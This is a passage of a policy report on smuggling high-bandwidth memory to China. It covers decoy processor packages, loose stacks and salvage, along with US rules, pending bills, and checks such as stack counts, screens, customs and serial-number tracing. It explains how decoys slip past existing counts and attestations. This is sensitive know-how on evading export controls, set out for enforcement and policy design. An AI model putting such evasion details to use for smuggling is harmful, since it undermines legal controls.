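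BIS also has little money for enforcement. In February 2026 AI Frontiers called its enforcement heavily under-resourced and urged Congress to grant the president's request for $303 million, a 60% increase. That implies an existing budget of about $190 million, not much more than smugglers will receive for HBM this year, based on Epoch AI's estimate. BIS must also use that budget to process licences, write rules and police every other product on the control list.

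### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its chip controls with a rule that mostly does not affect HBM. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement covers most of ECCN 3A090 but not paragraph c, the HBM entry, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The omission makes sense because a memory stack on its own cannot be rented out as computing power. The rule's summary of changes lists no amendment to the exclusion for co-packaged HBM.

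The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The new requirement would not catch a decoy package that passes as a weak processor, because weak processors are not advanced chips.

The more important changes are to the January 2025 presumption, under which foundries and packaging houses must presume that certain chips are powerful AI processors unless they can show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has now removed some of the ways to show this for chips from designers it has neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. BIS describes the affected designers as those in places where advanced chips need a licence.

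BIS has sharply cut back a fast track for approved packaging houses, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times. 이 writes that the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

The rule could hinder a smuggler whose design firm is in Malaysia or Singapore. Previously, an approved packaging house could clear a small decoy processor by truthfully attesting that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the firm can no longer use that route, its weak processor could need a licence as though it were a powerful one. A firm in South Korea or Taiwan would probably be unaffected, because neither is among the five countries. The location of the smuggler's firm described in The Information's report is not public.

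A member of the House has called on the government to enforce a Biden-era rule meant to make chipmakers check their customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Anyone who wants BIS to address decoys directly can ask for this in comments on the November rule, which are due by 19 January 2027.

### Proposals aimed at decoy packages

BIS could narrow the exclusion by setting a minimum total processing performance (TPP), below which a package with HBM would need a licence as memory. A minimum TPP of 1,600 would force a smuggler to use a working chip that performs at least 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A chip of exactly that speed would also need more than 270 mm² of silicon to stay out of paragraph a of ECCN 3A090. Such a chip would take substantial engineering, but in large numbers it should still be cheap compared with six stacks of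 HBM3E worth $24,000 in Shenzhen.

A minimum of 4,800 would close the gap completely, because every package with HBM would need a licence for China either as memory or as a powerful processor. It would also restrict harmless products with modest processors. BIS would have to examine each application or write a new exception, which smugglers could study.

Alternatively, BIS could deny the exclusion to any exporter who knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will remove the memory. This would place almost no burden on honest companies, and exporters could no longer rely on the argument that a decoy counts as a processor simply because it can compute. But investigators would have to prove the exporter's knowledge, so a smuggler who told nobody of his plans would be hard to convict. BIS would do best to make this change first, and to add a minimum performance level if the processors in seized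 packages turn out to be trivial.

Chinese firms used the month's notice before the 2024 controls to stockpile memory, and AI Frontiers recommends giving as little warning as possible in future. US law allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to issue export rules in final form without prior notice or public comment, as the agency notes in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). However, issuing rules this way gives allies and companies no chance to point out mistakes.

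#### Warnings to packaging houses

AI Frontiers wants BIS to warn chipmakers, packaging houses and other suppliers about orders in which the memory would be easy to remove after export. It does not propose new wording for the exclusion. Such guidance would take little effort and is familiar, since the December 2024 rule already added eight red flags, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The warnings would also make it much harder for suppliers to claim ignorance as a defence.

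The reported breakages suggest that some smugglers use packages built in the normal way, which the warning might miss. A mismatch between the processor and the memory would be a better sign. A packaging house can see that a small, slow chip is getting six stacks of the most expensive memory, and can ask who will buy it. Some honest start-ups would have to answer awkward questions about unfinished products. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that manufacturers already find it hard to classify the chips they make for other companies. Vague guidance could therefore also lead them to turn away small customers.

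#### Rewards and penalties

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who expose export violations. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2025. AI Frontiers supports anonymous reporting and large rewards funded by the penalties the government collects. Whistleblower rewards seem well suited to exposing the decoy trade, because it leaves few traces in public records but involves many people. An engineer at the design firm would know that the decoy processor had no customers, and a packaging technician might wonder why nobody asked for it to be tested.

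Rewards would bring BIS false and trivial tips as well as good ones, and someone would have to sort through them. The rewards would also be worth little if the government could not collect the penalty. A small design firm in Asia may have no assets within reach of a US court, so a witness could risk their career by reporting it and receive no reward.

Fines alone are unlikely to deter middlemen at current prices. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a large transaction. A dealer who bought 1,000 stacks for $500,000 and sold them for $4 million would make $3.5 million before costs and face a fine of up to $8 million. The expected fine would exceed the profit only if the dealer had more than a 44% chance of having to pay it. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people the United States can arrest.

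Packaging houses and distributors have more to lose. AI Frontiers recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies knowingly supplied memory in lightly assembled products, and punish any that did. BIS has threatened to put foreign companies that help to evade its November rule on the Entity List, a blacklist that can cut them off from US technology. Listing a large packaging house would hurt it far more than a fine, but it would also disrupt the supply of legitimate AI chips, so BIS could hardly list a company such as ASE without strong proof that managers knew the products were decoys.

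#### Controls in South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea could act closest to the source, since Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM under its jurisdiction. Tom's Hardware describes the smugglers' method as a way around both South Korean and US export controls, so a change in US law might not be enough. The South Korean government could require the makers to identify the final product and its buyer before they ship HBM to a small customer. Taiwan could ask its chip-packaging companies for the same information when the finished package leaves the island.

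A Korean check would apply to all new Korean HBM, including stacks to be packaged in Malaysia, but it would rely on the customer's description of a package that hasn't been made yet. A Taiwanese check would cover the actual package but miss packaging done outside Taiwan. Both would add paperwork to a very large legitimate trade, mostly with well-known customers. Exempting those customers would reduce the paperwork while still subjecting obscure design firms to the checks.

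### Bills in Congress

Congress is close to passing the broadest chip controls so far, but none of the provisions described in press reports covers decoy packages. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of three measures to the annual defence bill, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the bill.

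| Bill | Main provisions | Status in early December 2026 | Likely effect on HBM diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block other licences | Headed for the defence bill | May increase demand for Huawei chips and their memory |
| Chip Security Act | Has Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Headed for the defence bill | Could hinder salvage, but not decoys |
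| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment; gives partner countries 150 days to align their rules | Headed for the defence bill | May slow Chinese HBM production and so raise demand for diverted memory |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rewards people who report export violations | Introduced in April 2025; not one of the three bills Faisal lists | Could expose decoy suppliers |

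Two of these bills could make HBM smuggling more profitable. If Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's best chips, they will want more of Huawei's, and if CXMT cannot get equipment serviced, Huawei will need more foreign memory. The bills may well reduce China's total computing power, so this risk is not a reason to reject them, but it strengthens the case for dealing with decoys at the same time. The bill most relevant to decoys appears to have stalled in Congress.

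The chip industry has long resisted wider controls. Nvidia lobbied successfully in 2025 to have a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill. At the hearing on 3 December Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million on lobbying against it, and complained that Huang now claimed to support it. In an opinion column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argues for a defence bill that protects US technology without harming the AI chip industry.

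Lost sales are a large part of the industry's concern. Faisal reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter, and that the Dutch toolmaker ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. Negotiators have softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML could service restricted tools with US permission. Japan has similar worries about Tokyo Electron, which gets 45% of its revenue from China, according to AI Frontiers.

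Compliance costs are the more relevant objection to controls on packaged HBM. The November rule will reportedly hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging houses, which used the fast track for designers in third countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) devotes a separate part to comments and questions on the earlier due-diligence rule. Honest firms bear these costs on every order, while a smuggler can move to another packaging house.

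The argument about lost sales is much weaker for HBM. Samsung and SK Hynix can sell everything they make, so a stack that goes to a decoy could have gone to a legitimate customer. A narrower exclusion would mainly burden small chip designers and the companies that package for them, and the burden could be light if BIS aimed the change at sellers who know the memory will be removed.

### Bargaining with China

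HBM controls have been part of trade talks between the United States and China since at least August 2025. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly to Unveil AI Breakthrough, Potentially Cutting China's HBM Reliance* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that China was then seeking looser controls as part of a trade deal. The United States does not appear to have agreed, but its negotiators may be reluctant to tighten the controls just before a meeting because China wants them loosened.

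In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, a broader control that extended Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. BIS suspended the rule that November for a year as part of trade talks with China, then extended the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. China responded by extending its own suspension of export controls on 16 US entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

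The Affiliates Rule would help block some HBM diversion routes. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary already needs a licence to receive loose stacks. If its parent is on the Entity List, the rule could also restrict its purchases of packages that fall outside the HBM entry. The rule would not affect an independent smuggler who owns his own design firm. Its suspension therefore leaves a gap, but doesn't explain the decoy trade described in 2026.

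BIS was reportedly considering adding CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, to the Entity List in May 2025, and AI Frontiers believes it shelved the plan for similar diplomatic reasons. A case against a Taiwanese or Korean middleman would be less provocative than listing CXMT, but it could still embarrass both governments if the evidence led to Huawei.

Congress, by contrast, is trying to keep export controls in place. Senate Democrats including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren held a news conference to press President Trump on AI export controls while he met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The defence bill would make some controls harder to trade away, because BIS can suspend its own rules but not an act of Congress. The HBM control and its exclusion exist only in BIS's rules.

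The United States decided to license H200 sales partly to weaken Huawei. The argument is that Chinese companies will have less interest in Huawei's chips if they can buy a better American one, which also gives them HBM3E without importing any for domestic accelerators. AI Frontiers considers strong HBM controls essential to this strategy because it depends on Huawei's chips remaining inferior. The United States still reviews H200 licences case by case, but Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed chips. Chinese buyers who had counted on them may now turn to Huawei, which has already told some customers to find their own memory.

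## Counts, inspections and tracing that could reveal diverted memory

An HBM stack passes through only a few companies between a Korean factory and a Chinese accelerator, and most of them keep records. Investigators could look for diversion when someone orders the memory, packages it, exports it, receives it in China or builds it into a new chip. Ordering and packaging are the most promising stages for catching decoys, because a plan to package expensive memory with a weak processor looks odd well before the goods reach customs.

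| Point | What an investigator can check | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Sales records of makers and distributors | An obscure firm buying a lot of HBM | Memory that reached China inside a real accelerator |
| Packaging | Design files and stack counts | Costly memory beside a weak processor | The buyer's plan to remove the memory |
| Export | Declarations and the goods themselves | False descriptions, hidden goods | A decoy declared as a processor |
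| Arrival | Import records, visits to the buyer | Processors that nobody installed | Goods carried over the border undeclared |
| Use | Teardowns and serial numbers | The maker, perhaps the first buyer | Middlemen after the first buyer |

### License Exception HBM

US rules already require a count of stacks in one situation, when companies export memory under BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*. This section of the export regulations lets companies send some slower memory to China without applying for a licence. The memory's bandwidth density must be below 3.3 GB/s/mm², so only HBM2 and perhaps the slowest HBM2E can qualify.

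The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or in Country Group A:5, a list of close US partners that includes South Korea, and must not have a Chinese parent. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron qualify. A Taiwanese company does not, because Taiwan is in Country Group A:6.

The company that designed the finished chip must buy memory bound for China directly, and must not be otherwise barred from receiving it. The exporter must ship the stacks straight to the packaging site, and may not sell to distributors or use any other go-between except a freight or customs agent hired by the packaging site. Packaging may not take place at a Chinese facility that also makes advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that sales through distributors carry a greater risk of diversion, and that a direct sale forces the exporter to know who the designer is.

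A packaging site headquartered in the United States or a country in group A:5 or A:6, with no Chinese parent, only has to confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer. Any other site must return the finished chips to the exporter, who counts the memory stacks inside them before forwarding them to the designer. According to BIS (2024), this step lets the exporter confirm that no memory was diverted.

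In both cases the finished chips must stay below the performance limits for AI processors. A temporary general licence can lift that condition at the lower-risk sites, but BIS set it to expire for HBM at the end of 2026.

### How the count works

Suppose an exporter sends 10,000 stacks to a packaging site in China, and the finished chips that come back contain 9,850. The 150 missing stacks are 1.5% of the total, and any discrepancy above 1% is a red flag. The exporter must then hold the finished chips and stop sending HBM to that designer or packaging site until it can explain the discrepancy. If it can't, it has 60 days from discovering the discrepancy to report the quantities, the companies involved, the end use and its efforts to resolve the discrepancy.

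If only 100 stacks were missing, the discrepancy would be exactly 1% and would raise no red flag. The exporter must still confirm that the two numbers match, and BIS did not explain what should happen when they differ by 1% or less. At $15 per GB, 100 stacks of 16 GB would cost $24,000, so a thief would gain little by taking them.

Production losses are a bigger problem because the exporter counts only the stacks inside finished chips. A site that ruins 5% of its packages will therefore show a 5% discrepancy even if it steals nothing. The exporter can resolve the discrepancy by asking for the ruined packages and counting the stacks in them too. BIS expected only about ten reports a year under the exception, which suggests it foresaw few users or thought exporters would explain most discrepancies themselves.

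A decoy processor passes this test. If the packaging site puts all 10,000 stacks into 2,500 packages of four and returns every package, the discrepancy is zero. The exporter then forwards the packages to the designer, who can remove the stacks after the count is over. The performance condition doesn't catch the decoy either, because its performance is well below the limit.

The decoy shipments described in 2025 and 2026 would rarely have needed the exception. Loose stacks can normally go from South Korea to Taiwan without a licence, and shipments that don't need a licence aren't counted. The ban on distributors would have blocked the route that SemiAnalysis described, from Samsung through CoAsia to Faraday, but it applies only to companies that use the exception.

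Officials learn little more from US export filings. BIS created a code, C71, that lets them search the American filing system for shipments under the exception, but a shipment from South Korea to China does not normally appear there. The exporter must keep its counts on file, and BIS sees them only if it asks or if an unexplained discrepancy leads to a report.

BIS could make the count more useful by adding a check six months after delivery. The designer could show the exporter a random sample of the finished chips running with their memory still attached. If a company had removed the memory from every chip, checking any one of them would reveal it.

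### What a packaging house already knows

A packaging house that assembles a decoy knows both how many memory stacks go into each package and how large the logic die is. BIS relies on this knowledge in its January 2025 rule on foundries and packaging houses. The law firm WSGR notes that BIS accepts attestations from them because they should be able to make a "reliable assessment" of a chip's technical parameters.

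The attestation for a small chip covers only its transistor count, so a packaging house can clear a decoy chip without mentioning its memory. BIS could close this gap by adding the number of memory stacks and the processor's speed to the form.

Collecting the information should be manageable, since 이 counts 24 approved packaging houses worldwide, six of them Korean, including Samsung. BIS would also have to cover foundries that package their own chips, as well as houses that work only with older logic dies, which fall outside the rule.

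### A screen for odd products

With those figures, BIS or a packaging house could screen for products with far more memory than their processors need. One way is to divide memory bandwidth by total processing performance (TPP), the measure of speed in the US rules. Nvidia's H100 has 3,350 GB/s of bandwidth and performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Its ratio is therefore about 0.21 GB/s per point of TPP.

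A hypothetical processor that performs 10 trillion 16-bit operations per second and sits beside six stacks of HBM3E would have a TPP of 160. The stacks could deliver 7,200 GB/s, so its ratio of bandwidth to TPP would be 45, more than 200 times the H100's. The screen should use the bandwidth the stacks could reach, because a decoy processor may not be properly connected to them.

| Product | Memory bandwidth | TPP | GB/s per point of TPP | Multiple of H100 |
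|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 15,800 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Nvidia H20 | 4,000 GB/s | 2,370 | 1.7 | 8 |
| AMD Alveo U280, a card with a programmable chip | 460 GB/s | about 200 | 2.3 | 11 |
| Hypothetical processor at the 1,600 limit, six HBM3E stacks | 7,200 GB/s | 1,600 | 4.5 | 21 |
| Hypothetical weak processor, six HBM3E stacks | 7,200 GB/s | 160 | 45 | 213 |
| Network processor with two HBM2E stacks | 920 GB/s | Close to zero | No meaningful value | – |

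The screen would raise false alarms for legitimate products like those in the table. The H20 has a large memory, which makes it good at running language models. A programmable chip, or FPGA, has circuits that the customer can rearrange after purchase, so its TPP depends partly on how the customer sets it up. Some buyers want it for searching or moving data, which takes little arithmetic. A network processor uses HBM to hold data packets while they wait for a free line. It does hardly any of the arithmetic that TPP measures, so its ratio can be higher than any decoy's.

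A threshold of 20 times the H100's ratio would flag both hypothetical processors but not the H20 or the U280. However, it would also flag nearly every network processor with HBM. A lower threshold would flag the programmable chips too.

The memory's share of the package's value distinguishes these products better. AI Frontiers estimates that memory accounts for about half of an AI chip's production cost. In the weak processor, six 24 GB stacks at $15 per GB would cost $2,160. If the logic die and packaging cost $200, memory would account for 92% of the total. The U280 sold for thousands of dollars but has only 8 GB of HBM, worth about $120 at the same price per GB. A network processor also tends to have a large, expensive logic die and only a few stacks.

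The value screen is less reliable when memory prices surge. If the price of HBM quadruples and nothing else changes, its share of an ordinary AI chip's production cost rises from 50% to 80%. A fixed limit of 80% would then start to flag real accelerators, so BIS would have to adjust the limit as prices moved. The screen also depends on the prices companies report, and a seller can overstate its processor's value.

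Together, the two measures could produce a short list of suspected decoys, though neither can prove that a processor is one. Suppose packaging houses make 200 products with HBM, of which five are decoys, and the screen catches four of the decoys and wrongly flags 10% of the other products. The list would have about 24 products, and only one in six would be a decoy, but reviewing that many is a modest task. Reviewers could ask for software, technical manuals and the names of customers who run the chip, which an honest designer can supply but a decoy's designer would have to invent. Calling one of the supposed customers might expose the deception.

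### Customs inspection

The most telling facts are harder to see once a package reaches customs. A declaration gives the exporter, the recipient, and the type, quantity and value of the goods. US rules also require the commercial invoice for a tangible export to identify any HBM controlled under 3A090.c, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. But an exporter who believes, or pretends to believe, that a decoy counts as a processor will leave that out, so the invoice will reflect the exporter's own reading of the law, which is the point in dispute.

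X-rays have limited value for a similar reason. A cargo scanner can show that a box labelled as clothing contains electronics, but it cannot show the layers of a memory stack. A laboratory X-ray can locate the stacks in a package, as TechInsights does in its teardowns. But even a perfect image of a decoy would show memory beside a logic die, just as in a real accelerator. The officer would need to know what the processor can do, which requires the design files or a working test.

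The goods are also small. A hundred packages the size of an Nvidia Hopper would cover a third of a square metre in a single layer, and the 600 stacks inside them would be worth $2.4 million at the Shenzhen price of $4,000 a stack. AI servers worth that much would fill several pallets.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 implies about 400,000 smuggled stacks. If they left the packaging countries in boxes of 100 packages with six stacks each, they would fill about 667 boxes. The chance of catching any one box is *pq*, where *p* is the share of boxes that officers open and *q* is the chance that they recognise the contents. The chance of catching at least one box is 1 − (1 − *pq*)^667, assuming that officers choose boxes at random and that one seizure doesn't change the smugglers' behaviour.

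| Boxes opened | Decoys recognised when opened | Boxes caught per year, on average | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 13 | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 10% | 1.3 | 74% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.13 | 12% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.7 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.67 | 49% |

Without advance information, customs officers probably recognise decoys at a rate near the bottom of the table, because the contents match the declaration. Training officers to recognise ten times as many decoys would work as well as opening ten times as many boxes, and would delay far less honest trade. The cheapest way to raise the recognition rate is to give customs a list of design firms whose products failed the screen.

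Seizures alone would barely reduce smugglers' profits. If officers open 2% of boxes and recognise a tenth of the decoys in them, smugglers lose one box in 500, a trivial loss when the memory sells for many times its purchase price. Seizures would be more useful as evidence of how the packages are made.

Officers in Taiwan, South Korea or Southeast Asia would have to make that seizure, because customs officers in Hong Kong and mainland China have no duty to enforce US export rules. Mainland officers might stop a courier for evading import tax, but they would have little reason to share what they found with the US government.

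### Serial numbers

Diverted memory can still carry evidence of its origin. JEDEC's HBM standard provides for an electronic record in the base die of the maker, the year and week of manufacture, and a serial number. A processor or test machine can read this record through the stack's test connections, which makes it more reliable than marks on the surface, but a laboratory could read it only if the stack still responds.

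Samsung and SK Hynix probably know which customer received each serial number, or at least each production batch, because they need to trace faulty parts. If so, one readable stack from a new Huawei accelerator could do more than identify the maker:

- A stack shipped to a Chinese customer before the controls took effect would point to the stockpile.
- A stack sold in 2026 to an obscure design firm would point to a decoy.
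- A stack sold to Nvidia would point to salvage, or to theft from Nvidia's supply chain.

Investigators could lose the trail at a distributor that kept poor records. They would also need the memory maker's cooperation, which it might be reluctant to give if the answer could expose it to penalties. Packaging houses could make tracing more reliable by recording the serial numbers of the memory in each finished package. They could read the numbers during electrical testing, so the extra cost should be small.

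### Checks on customers

Tracing identifies a buyer after the memory has left the maker. A maker could prevent the sale by checking its customers first, but such checks can fail badly, as they did with TSMC's logic dies for Huawei. According to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), the intermediary, Sophgo, ordered roughly $500 million of wafers as if they were for its own products.

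A memory maker would have even less information than TSMC did. TSMC manufactured the logic dies and had their design, whereas a memory maker sells a standard part and may never see the processor. The orders would also be smaller, since Epoch AI estimates the whole trade in 2026 at only about $144 million.

Makers have a strong reason to try. The House Select Committee on China writes that TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty and has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. A maker could ask a small customer for a sample processor, run it, and compare the customer's memory orders with its sales of finished chips. A firm that buys 60,000 stacks for a six-stack design should be able to account for about 10,000 processors, allowing for packaging losses. A customer could defeat this comparison with forged sales records unless the maker also contacted some buyers.

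Site visits work best when the buyer should still have the goods. An inspector could ask the supposed buyer of the decoy processors to show them running in servers. But a trading company in Hong Kong may say it resold them, and the inspector would then have to find the next company. US officials need Beijing's consent to make these checks in mainland China.

Visits would be less effective against small-scale salvage. If a workshop had stripped ten of a data centre's 1,000 licensed H200s, an inspector who checked 50 at random would have about a 40% chance of finding any of the ten missing. A full count would reveal that all ten were missing, but the owner could say that those accelerators had failed.

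### Location checks

The Chip Security Act could lead to location tracking for exported AI chips. In one common design, a trusted server sends a coded message to the accelerator, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. The round-trip time sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so an accelerator that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of the server. A smuggler cannot make the signal travel faster, although a slow network can make a nearby chip seem far away.

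The method can't work for HBM that isn't attached to a processor. A stack has a serial number but no means of signing a message, no network connection and no power when boxed. The processor in a decoy package could in theory do the signing, but the smuggler designed it and may never switch it on. A requirement that applied only to AI chips also would not cover such a weak processor.

Location checks could help detect salvage, because an H200 stops responding once someone takes it apart. The owner would then have to explain why it stopped. Broken accelerators also stop responding, so a missed response would only show an inspector where to start looking.

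Memory makers could go further by building a lock into the base die that lets a stack work only with the processor it was first paired with. This would make salvaged memory useless to Huawei unless someone broke the lock. It would stop decoys only if the memory maker controlled the pairing, since a smuggler who held the key could pass it on with the memory. A lock would also take years to design and agree on, and it would not affect HBM3E already in circulation.

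### Decoys, loose stacks and salvage compared

Salvage avoids the early checks that are most useful against decoys. Nvidia orders the memory for an H200 openly, a reputable company packages it with a powerful processor, and nothing about the product would look odd in screening. If the sale has a licence, the export declaration is accurate too. The first suspicious event happens inside China, when the accelerator is retired and a workshop takes it apart.

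US rules follow accelerators more closely than memory after export. Morrison Foerster explain that, under the November 2026 rule, a data centre that begins to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of TPP, equal to about 760 H100s, can need a licence even though its chips left the United States earlier. This gives data centre operators outside China a reason to keep good records of their accelerators, and those records could also reveal missing ones.

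| Route | Most revealing evidence | Who has it | Main difficulty | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy packages | HBM orders and packaging plans for a weak processor | Memory makers, distributors, packaging houses | Distinguishing decoys from unusual but real products | Good before export, poor afterwards |
| Loose smuggled stacks | HBM orders from a firm with no packaging plans | Memory makers, distributors | Resale through several countries | Fair at the order and at customs |
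| Salvage | Missing accelerators, serial numbers from Nvidia's supply | Data centres, Nvidia, memory makers | Accelerators also leave service for honest reasons | Poor until the memory turns up in another chip |

Customs officers can recognise loose HBM stacks more easily than decoys, because finding bare HBM in a box labelled as processors shows that the declaration is false. But loose stacks do not need a packaging house, so there is one fewer company that could notice something wrong.

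Salvage is unlikely to be detected, but this is less of a problem than it seems because there are few dead accelerators and stripping working ones is rarely profitable. If that changed, sellers could require customers to return failed accelerators, or destroy them in front of a witness, before receiving replacements. This rule would be easy to apply to new H200s sold under licence, but it would not cover the A100s and H100s smuggled into China, because their owners have no official seller to return them to.
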